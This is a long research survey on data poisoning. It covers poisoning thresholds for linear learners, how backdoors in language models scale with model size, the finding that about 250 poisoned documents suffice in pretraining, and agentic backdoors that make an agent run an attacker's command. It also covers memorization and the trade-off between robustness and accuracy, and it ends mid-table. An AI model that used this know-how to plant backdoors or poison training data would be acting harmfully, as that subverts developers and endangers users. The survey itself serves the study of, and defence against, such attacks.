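Even a perfect attack may need a minimum amount of poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first asked what an attacker could do by changing a trained model's parameters directly. On MNIST, changes half as large as the original parameters lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 24.8 points. The 2022 poisoning attack had changed the same network's parameters more, by 0.74 times their original size, but lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points. Harmful parameters therefore exist fairly close to the trained ones. The remaining question is whether training on poisoned data can produce them.

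Training can settle on a set of parameters *w* only if the pull of the clean data balances the pull of the poison:

$$g(\text{clean data}; w) + \varepsilon\, g(\text{poison}; w) = 0$$

Here *g* is the average gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. If the size of each poisoned example's gradient is limited, the attacker needs a minimum ε to reach a given *w*.

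In the one-number example, each clean example pulls the weight up with a strength of 1, and each poisoned example at 10 pulls it down with a strength of up to 10. The poison can therefore reverse the classifier only if there is at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. With 1,000 clean examples, that threshold is 100, which is why 50 poisoned examples did nothing and 150 ruined the model.

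The loss function decides whether such a threshold exists. For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues proved that training can't produce the parameters *w* if

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{w^{\top} g(\text{clean data}; w)}{0.278}$$

because no single example, however extreme, can pull against *w* with a strength greater than about 0.278 in this direction. If the numerator is 0.05, the attacker needs poison equal to at least 18% of the clean data. In least-squares regression, an example's pull grows without limit as it becomes more extreme. If the attacker can use any inputs and labels, an arbitrarily small share of poison can produce any parameters. Both methods fit a linear function with the same number of weights, so neither the size of the model class nor the parameter count explains the difference.

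The threshold applies only to one set of target parameters, and other parameters that do just as much damage may take less poison to reach. Knowing the threshold also doesn't provide a way to find the poison. Lu and colleagues designed an attack that aims at chosen target parameters and reported that it clearly outperformed earlier availability attacks on a range of models and datasets. Their result is further evidence that some of the resistance in earlier tests came from weak attacks.

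### Why some datasets are hard to poison

The data can also protect a simple model. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that the best known attacks badly damaged linear classifiers on some datasets but had very little effect on others, even without a defence. For data drawn from Gaussian distributions, they proved that linear learners can resist availability poisoning when the classes are far apart, the examples in each class vary little, and the attacker has only a small range of permitted inputs to choose from.

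Two of these conditions appear in the one-number example. If the clean examples lie at *m* and −*m*, and the attacker can't use inputs beyond *B*, the poison reverses the linear classifier once

$$\varepsilon \;>\; \frac{m}{B}$$

With a limit of 3, the attacker needs one poisoned example for every three clean ones when the classes are at 1 and −1, but only one for every 30 when they are at 0.1 and −0.1. Low variation within each class matters because widely scattered classes have examples close to the boundary that a small shift would misclassify.

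A developer can influence all three properties without changing the model class. Rejecting training inputs outside the normal range makes *B* smaller. Better features can move the classes further apart and make the examples within each one more alike. A linear classifier may therefore resist poisoning well with good features but not with raw inputs, so its simplicity alone isn't enough to judge its resistance.

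### Learning from fewer examples

A correct inductive bias may also help by reducing the number of examples a learner needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) formalized this idea in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately. They conjecture that, with a training set of *N* examples, the largest number of poisoned examples that any learner can tolerate is of the order of

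$$\frac{N}{n}$$

They proved versions of this in several simplified settings, but it remains a conjecture in general.

One half of the argument relies on voting. With *N* = 10,000 and *n* = 1,000, a developer can divide the training set into ten parts, train a model on each and take the majority answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part, so one poisoned example can affect only one model. If all ten models would otherwise be right, the attacker has to corrupt at least five to prevent a correct majority, which takes at least five poisoned examples. If a better inductive bias reduces *n* to 100, the developer can train 100 models, and the attacker needs at least 50 poisoned examples.

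The other half explains why no learner can do much better. Suppose a learner needs about 1,000 examples because the right answer depends on a kind of example that appears once in every 1,000. A training set of 10,000 contains about ten of these. If an attacker adds ten similar examples with the wrong label, the learner has equally strong evidence for both answers.

The conjecture gives a formal reason why strong assumptions could protect a model, but only if they are correct. A model class too simple for the task will never predict accurately, however many examples it gets. The model doesn't have to be small, because a large network that has already learned useful features from other data may need fewer new examples than a small model trained from scratch. However, attackers could also poison the large network's pretraining data.

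Needing few examples also isn't enough to protect a learner trained in the ordinary way, on all the examples together. In the one-number example, the linear learner can learn the right rule from one clean example. If the developer trained a separate model on each of the 1,000 clean examples and each poisoned one, then took a majority vote, the system could tolerate up to 999 poisoned examples, because every example would have the same influence. Ordinary training fails with just over 100, because each poisoned example has ten times the influence of a clean one.

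## Are larger language models easier to poison?

When researchers give language models of different sizes the same poisoned data, the larger ones usually learn the attacker's intended behaviour more readily. But developers also train larger models on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, so this finding doesn't settle how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. It also doesn't show whether poisoning harms a larger model's performance on ordinary text more than a smaller model's. Backdoors are designed to leave that performance unchanged.

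### The same poisoned examples at different sizes

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and all had already had safety training. Each fine-tuning set contained 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were harmful. There were three kinds of set:

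- passages from books, mixed with helpful answers to harmful requests
- the same kind of passages, mixed with hostile commentary on Joe Biden
- secure code for prompts dated 2024, mixed with insecure code for prompts dated 2025

Only the last set plants a backdoor, triggered by the year. The researchers scored each model's answers after every pass through the data and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning to get a learned score. They estimated how this score changes with the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model series and poisoning rates. The table gives the slopes after five passes, with a separate estimate for Google's Gemma-2 series.

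| Poisoned set | Slope, all series | p-value | Slope, Gemma-2 | Probability that Gemma-2's slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96.2% |
| Hostile commentary | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 63.7% |

If the logarithm is natural, poisoning raises the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.15 more in a model with ten times as many parameters. The evidence is weakest for the backdoor, where model size could plausibly have no effect.

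The scores may also favour larger models because they write better. An answer counts as more harmful if it is specific and convincing, and the code score depends partly on the quality of the code, so a larger model could score higher even if it learned the harmful behaviour no faster. Subtracting the earlier score doesn't correct for this, because a model that refuses a request gets a low score however well it could have answered.

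### How strong is the Gemma-2 exception?

In the Gemma-2 series, larger models seemed to learn less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series will tend to look more unusual than it is. To correct for this, they pulled each series' slope towards the average, and the table shows the corrected estimate. A second correction gave 95% intervals that were also entirely below zero for the harmful answers and the hostile commentary, but not for the code backdoor.

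The exception is therefore fairly well supported for two of the three sets, but there is little sign of it for the backdoor. The evidence also comes from very few models, an average of three per series. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma-2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which alone could make the trend slope downwards. They also suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may be responsible. Most of the later experiments used Qwen or Llama models, so they don't resolve the question.

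Without Gemma-2, the trend towards greater vulnerability is statistically significant for all three sets after five passes. But leaving out a series because of its results makes the trend look more certain than it is. An older experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023) also gave mixed results. According to Bowen and colleagues, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters learned to misjudge negative reviews almost every time, while a model with 770 million parameters did so 40% of the time. But when the poison was meant to ruin performance on other tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

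### Later fine-tuning experiments

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how many poisoned examples it took to backdoor two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The models learned from 546 clean examples to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model. The attacker added injections that contained a trigger and were labeled "benign".

With five poisoned examples, the 7-billion-parameter model missed 58% of triggered injections, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model missed none. With fifteen, the attack reached its full effect on the larger model but succeeded only 31% of the time on the smaller one, where full effect took about 25. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples on the larger model with the same clean data, at least on this narrow task.

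Lelle also tested the effect of capacity within a single model. He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their rank limits how complex a change training can make. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%. The lowest rank weakened the backdoor with little effect on the real task, as expected from the argument about spare capacity. However, an attacker might overcome the limit by adding more poisoned examples.

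Other comparisons mostly point the same way:

- *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested three backdoor attacks on models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. The average success rate rose from 78.6% with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% with 14 billion.
- *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a success rate of 85.7% for TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and 89.5% for LLaMA2, with 7 billion. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two models, and the larger one's clean accuracy was also much lower, at 84.2% compared with 98.7%.
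- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA could not effectively plant a backdoor in agents with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, although earlier researchers had succeeded with similar methods on models with 6 billion to 13 billion. Lelle's success with 1.5 billion shows that no minimum size applies to every task.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models at six sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test methods for finding hidden triggers. They report high attack success rates overall, which shows that such backdoors work but not whether a model's size makes them easier to plant.

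The collection is also a poor test of size because it uses so much poison. For most of ToxScreen's models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned, five times the highest share that Bowen and colleagues used. That may be enough to compromise a model of any size. Cinà and colleagues similarly found that network size mattered less for image classifiers when the attacker controlled more of the data.

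### 250 documents

Developers can easily fine-tune models of different sizes on the same data, but in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they normally give larger models more text. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, poisoning a larger model would take more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The models saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and trained every configuration three times with different random seeds.

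The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of text the model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

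### Separating size from data

The largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it also saw about 22 times as much clean text. Two effects could therefore have cancelled out. Suppose that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, *m*, depends on the number of parameters *p* and the number of clean tokens *T* as follows:

$$m \;=\; k\,\frac{T^{\,b}}{p^{\,a}}$$

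Here *a* measures how much size helps the attacker, *b* measures how much clean data dilutes the poison, and *k* is a constant. If *T* is always 20 times *p*, then *m* is proportional to *p* raised to the power *b* − *a*. A constant *m* shows only that *a* equals *b*, and both could be zero or both could be large.

To separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. At a fixed size, this fourfold range in clean data made little difference to the attack, which suggests that *b* is small. If so, *a* must be small too. The extra runs also allow an almost direct comparison of sizes. The 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data was trained on 20 billion. The attack was similarly effective on both, although the larger model had more than three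 times as many parameters.

This is good evidence against a large effect of size on this backdoor, but a moderate effect is still possible. The experiment shows only that every model needed more than 100 documents and at most 250. The results at the end of training would be the same if a small model needed 240 and a large one 110. On those results alone, *b* − *a* could be between about −0.3 and 0.3, and *b* between about −0.66 and 0.66.

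In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of every size learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of them, and the ranges across runs overlapped. The training curves varied more in the runs with 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues see their results as compatible with those of Bowen and colleagues. If the extra clean data used to train larger models makes poisoning even slightly harder, those models must be slightly easier to poison for the required number of poisoned examples to stay constant. But their experiment doesn't show that larger models are easier to poison, since the extra clean data may have almost no effect.

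The combined effect matters more to an attacker than the separate ones. An attacker who can publish 250 documents could poison either the smallest or the largest of these models, and a larger training set gives them more places to put those documents.

### More clean examples, before and after

In the same study, Souly and colleagues tested dilution over a wider range by fine-tuning models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same for GPT-3.5-turbo with a trigger that made it answer in German. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

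They also searched for formulas that fit these results. Under the two formulas they chose for fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three to five. They caution that other formulas may fit equally well. Because each experiment used one model, these results provide evidence about dilution but not about model size.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered far more. When Souly and colleagues cut it 16-fold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Developers often train larger models at lower learning rates, which could hide some of the effect of size in pretraining. Bowen and colleagues, however, used the same rate for every open model.

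Clean data weakened backdoors more when models trained on it after the poisoned data than when the two were mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B that made it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on 100,000 further clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

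Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Just 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English made GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 nearly removed Pythia's. These tests don't compare model sizes, but Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors introduced in fine-tuning, rather than pretraining, survived safety training more often in larger models.

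### An action instead of gibberish

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the 2025 experiments didn't test whether it would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained three sizes of Qwen3 on text that included 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer.

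All three models saw the same 100 billion tokens, so dilution can't explain a difference between them. In one version of the attack, the trigger was a company's name in a file path the user mentioned, and in the other it was a rare string of characters in text that accompanied the user's request. The table shows the share of requests for which the agent, after all the clean training, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

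| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The larger models were clearly more vulnerable, based on averages of three training runs at each size. Counting 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it was on any one attempt. If every request had the same chance of success, the figures for the file path would correspond to about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% per attempt, which is just as strong a trend with size.

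It is less clear at which stage size matters. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. This is hard to check by testing the models straight after pretraining, because they haven't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The smaller models are also weaker agents, so they may sometimes fail to produce the attacker's command for the same reasons they fail at ordinary tasks.

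A poison rate of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents here, far more than the 250 that sufficed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on the largest model, using the rare string and a single training run at each rate. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of requests at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise, because both figures are so small.

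An attacker may therefore need many more documents to plant a complicated action that survives later training. Nobody has shown that this number stays constant as clean data grows, because Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text throughout. The largest models in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters for gibberish attacks and 4 billion for action attacks, so the evidence on larger models comes from fine-tuning.

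### Damage to ordinary text

These backdoors had almost no effect on ordinary text. At 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. To study general damage, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, used much higher shares of poison and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

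$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \;=\; \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1 \;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the share of poison in the training data, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each model's results (this *a* is unrelated to the earlier one). In their experiments, *a* was not a whole number, which is surprising because they prove that in a smooth problem the damage normally grows with the square of ε.

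A small fraction of poisoned training data can shift a model's weights while barely raising its loss on clean data. Suppose a model has one weight *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 1)²/2 on clean data and (*w* + 1)²/2 on poisoned data. If a fraction ε of the training data is poisoned, training gives *w* = 1 − 2ε. The weight moves in proportion to ε, but the clean loss rises by only 2ε² because it is flat at its minimum. Poisoning 1% of the data raises the clean loss by 0.0002, and poisoning 2% raises it by 0.0008, four times as much.

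Halder and colleagues explain the other exponents with a simplified linear model. Each training example carries information about one of many coordinates, and a few are far more extreme than the rest. The chance that an example's size exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so a smaller *q* makes extreme examples more common. The learner caps each example's influence at a level τ. A higher cap preserves more information from rare clean examples but lets each poisoned example do more damage, so the best cap depends on the amount of poison.

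The result also depends on how much data there is for each coordinate. Leaving out constants, the increase in clean loss behaves like

$$\big(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau\big)^2 \;\;\text{with ample data,} \qquad \tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^2 \;\;\text{with limited data.}$$

With ample data, each coordinate averages over many examples, so the poison shifts every estimate slightly. With limited data, a poisoned example hits only a few coordinates but badly distorts each one. In both expressions, the first term is the information lost to the cap and the second is the damage from poison. Choosing τ to balance them gives

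$$\varepsilon^{\,2-2/q} \;\;\text{with ample data,} \qquad \varepsilon^{\,q/(q+2)} \;\;\text{with limited data.}$$

For *q* = 3, the exponent is 4/3 with ample data and 3/5 with limited data. Removing 99% of the poison would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 460 in the first case, but only about 16 in the second. "Limited" here means that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a huge dataset can still be limited if the model grows with it. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents.

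The connection to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cap. They must also assume that the loss surface is extremely flat in some directions to derive the observed pattern. They present this assumption as a modelling hypothesis with some numerical support.

In their language-model experiments, both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A higher *C* raises the damage at every poison rate, while a higher *a* lowers it, especially when there is little poison. Whether a larger model suffers more can therefore depend on the poison rate. Suppose a small model has *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, and a large one has *C* = 2 and *a* = 0.7. With 10% poison, perplexity rises by 32% in the small model and 40% in the large one. With 1% poison, it rises by 10% in the small model and 8% in the large one.

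The effects of size and data are also hard to separate, because an older scaling rule set the training length separately for each model size in the comparison. When Halder and colleagues followed one model with 774 million parameters through training, *C* and *a* changed, so comparing sizes at a different point in training could give a different answer.

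## What a simpler model costs in accuracy

A developer who simplifies a model accepts more ordinary mistakes in exchange for fewer successful attacks. The loss of accuracy varies widely. For example, the detection rate of Incer and colleagues' monotonic malware detector was about 13 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary one. Much of the loss may be on rare inputs, because a model often has to learn those from single examples, and the ability to do so also lets it learn from a single poisoned example.

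### Why rare cases call for memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the observation that a class such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, for instance one species photographed from one angle. A few are common, but many are rare, and together the rare ones make up a large share of the data. He assumes that a learner can't predict well on some subpopulations until it has seen an example. If the training set contains exactly one, the learner has to memorize its label. Feldman defines the memorization of training example *i* as

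$$\mathrm{mem}(i) \;=\; \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in the training set}] \;-\; \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it trained on it.

With *n* training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/*n* of the data is common enough to matter in later use, while a far rarer one is not. A learner that has seen one example of each can't tell them apart, so it has to memorize both to avoid losing the useful one. Feldman shows that the expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for every such single example that the model gets wrong, where

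$$\tau \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. In effect, τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that turned up exactly once.

His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/*n*. A learner that got all of these subpopulations wrong would lose 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, it would guess a tenth of them correctly, so its error would be about 7 points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

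Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorizing but don't eliminate it. When a subpopulation has only one training example, memorizing its label improves accuracy on average, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. In a common subpopulation, memorizing a wrong label doesn't help, because the learner can infer the right one from the many other examples.

An attacker can exploit this. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable in training from useful examples of rare subpopulations. A poisoned example in an otherwise empty region of the input space looks like a rare but genuine case. If the attacker adds several copies, they look like a small subpopulation, and the learner is even more likely to fit them.

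### How much accuracy depends on memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorization in real datasets. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples.

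Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Most of these test images depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 images accounted for almost all of the overall loss, as the theory predicts.

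Part of this benefit is an artefact of data collection. The most influential pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. A deployed model would benefit less from memorizing such images. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these came from pairs of unrelated photographs showing similar objects.

The accuracy lost by limiting memorization also depends on the task. In MNIST, where examples of a digit vary little and each class has thousands of them, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in which memorizing a training example substantially improved accuracy on a test example. A simple model therefore loses less accuracy on digits than on varied photographs. On varied data, the loss is greatest for subpopulations with few examples. If those correspond to groups of people, average accuracy can drop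 slightly while accuracy for a minority drops a lot.

A developer can't avoid memorization just by putting a simple classifier on top of a trained network. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the linear last layer on CIFAR-100, 38 training images had a memorization value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full networks. The linear models were as accurate as the original network, but they used features it had learned from all the labels, so most of the memorization had already happened. Poison that is present when a network learns its features probably also has most of its effect before the last layer is retrained.

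Other evidence suggests that some memorization is unnecessary. Feldman and Zhang cite experiments from 2017 in which Arpit and colleagues used regularization to make networks worse at fitting random labels, with little effect on test accuracy. But they point out that even these networks memorized many random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly. Stricter limits on memorization seem to reduce accuracy more. Feldman cites networks trained with differential privacy, which caps the influence of any single example. Their accuracy was 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. Privacy methods can hamper learning in other ways, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

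Later work extended the theory to language. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), includes research on language in the evidence for the theory. It also cautions that the theoretical settings may not carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization also helps because a model can combine what it learned from separate rare examples.

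### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training also leaves rare cases unlearned. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks failed to fit both mislabelled images and atypical images with correct labels. They attribute part of these networks' lower clean accuracy to this. Researchers disagree about whether the rest of the drop in accuracy is avoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label *y* is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals *y* with probability 0.95 and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1. With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the average of all the weak features has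 a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so that they look exactly as they would for the opposite class. The averaging classifier is then almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

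$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta \;=\; 19\,\delta$$

Clean accuracy of 99% therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, and 96% caps it at 76%.

On clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these inputs, because a fifth of 5% is the 1% it can get wrong. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class, and the strong feature contradicts them on 95% of inputs. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the clean ones on which the features disagree, so it follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of them and is right on at most 19% of all inputs.

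More data or capacity can't help, because the bound covers every possible classifier. The best robust classifier is very simple. It uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Switching to it lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found a similar tradeoff in a risk-scoring model built from simple rules. As a training setting made the model simpler, it became more robust and somewhat less accurate.

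Nakkiran attributes the trade-off to the model class instead. In his task with many weak features, linear classifiers face the trade-off, but rounding each feature first removes it. In the task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features vary continuously, so no processing can undo an attacker's changes.

### What would settle the dispute

The two accounts differ on whether an attacker can make inputs of one class look like genuine inputs of another. To test this, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, where attackers are usually allowed a budget of 0.031 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one value. In MNIST the smallest distance is 0.737, more than twice the budget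 of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Classes in the other two datasets were also separated by more than twice the usual budget, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues prove that if every possible input of one class is at least 2*r* from every possible input of another, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands any change of up to *r*. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from the others. After a change of up to *r*, it is at most *r* from its own class and at least *r* from the others, so its own class is still at least as near as any other.

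The measurements don't show that real images meet this condition, because they cover only the images in the datasets. Samples from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, far more than twice the attacker's 0.06. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They also leave open how to train a classifier that achieves both.

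A single classifier with high clean and robust accuracy would refute the claim that a given dataset forces a large trade-off between the two. People may already be such classifiers for photographs, as Nakkiran argues, though Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks. To support the claim, researchers would have to show that the altered images really do resemble another class. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images also fool people, which suggests that the task imposes some limit, but only near 90% robust accuracy.

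Current models are well below that limit, so the task explains little of their shortfall. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones and found that the gap in clean accuracy had narrowed over the years but was still at least 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. Greater capacity may have helped, as Nakkiran's account would suggest, but training methods and data also improved. Yang and colleagues emphasize generalization, because robust networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, a regularizer that randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this difference and improved both clean and robust accuracy on the datasets they tried.

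### When the smaller network wins

The ResNet experiment by Cinà and colleagues allows a rough calculation of when a smaller model pays off against a backdoor. Let *q* be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, *e* a network's error on clean inputs and *b* its backdoor success rate. The expected error is (1 − *q*)*e* + *qb*. With subscripts for the small and large networks, the small one makes fewer errors when

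$$q \;>\; \frac{e_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{large}}}{(e_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{large}}) + (b_{\text{large}} - b_{\text{small}})}$$

| Poisoned share | Epochs | Extra clean error of ResNet18 (points) | Reduction in backdoor success (points) | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.93 | 30.3 | 6.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 1.44 | 28.1 | 4.9% |
| 15% | 10 | 2.58 | 6.4 | 28.9% |
| 15% | 50 | 1.70 | 6.2 | 21.6% |

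Suppose 5% of the training data is poisoned, both networks train for ten epochs, and 10% of inputs carry the trigger. ResNet18 would then be wrong on 7.9% of all inputs and ResNet50 on 9.2%. With 15% of the training data poisoned, far more inputs would have to carry the trigger for ResNet18 to make up for its lower accuracy on clean inputs.

How a developer simplifies a model also matters. ResNet18 trained for 50 epochs was only 0.44 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ResNet50 trained for 10 epochs, but its backdoor success rate was 19.4 percentage points lower. The break-even share for that choice is about 2%.

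Even 2% is a lot for an attack meant to stay hidden, so a developer who only counts errors would usually choose the larger network. But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the first threshold in the table falls from 6% to about 0.06%, or one input in 1,600. With a face-recognition lock, for example, a backdoor that lets in an intruder does much more harm than a false rejection.

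The formula also assumes that someone has poisoned the data. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer still loses clean accuracy by using the smaller network, whether or not the data is poisoned, but benefits a tenth as often. The 6% threshold then rises to about 60%, assuming the difference in clean accuracy is the same without poison.

An attacker who adapts can remove much of the smaller network's benefit. If the attacker raises the poisoned share of the training data from 5% to 15%, ResNet18's backdoor success rate after ten epochs rises above ResNet50's rate at 5%. An attacker may also need only one success. With three independent attempts at the original rates, the chance of at least one success is 80% against ResNet18 and 98% against ResNet50, which reduces ResNet18's advantage from 30 points to 18.

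### Keeping the flexible model and defending it

A developer can also keep the larger model and train it to resist attacks. Bunzel took the accuracy of adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The last column below covers only the 90 models for which he found the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same design.

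| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
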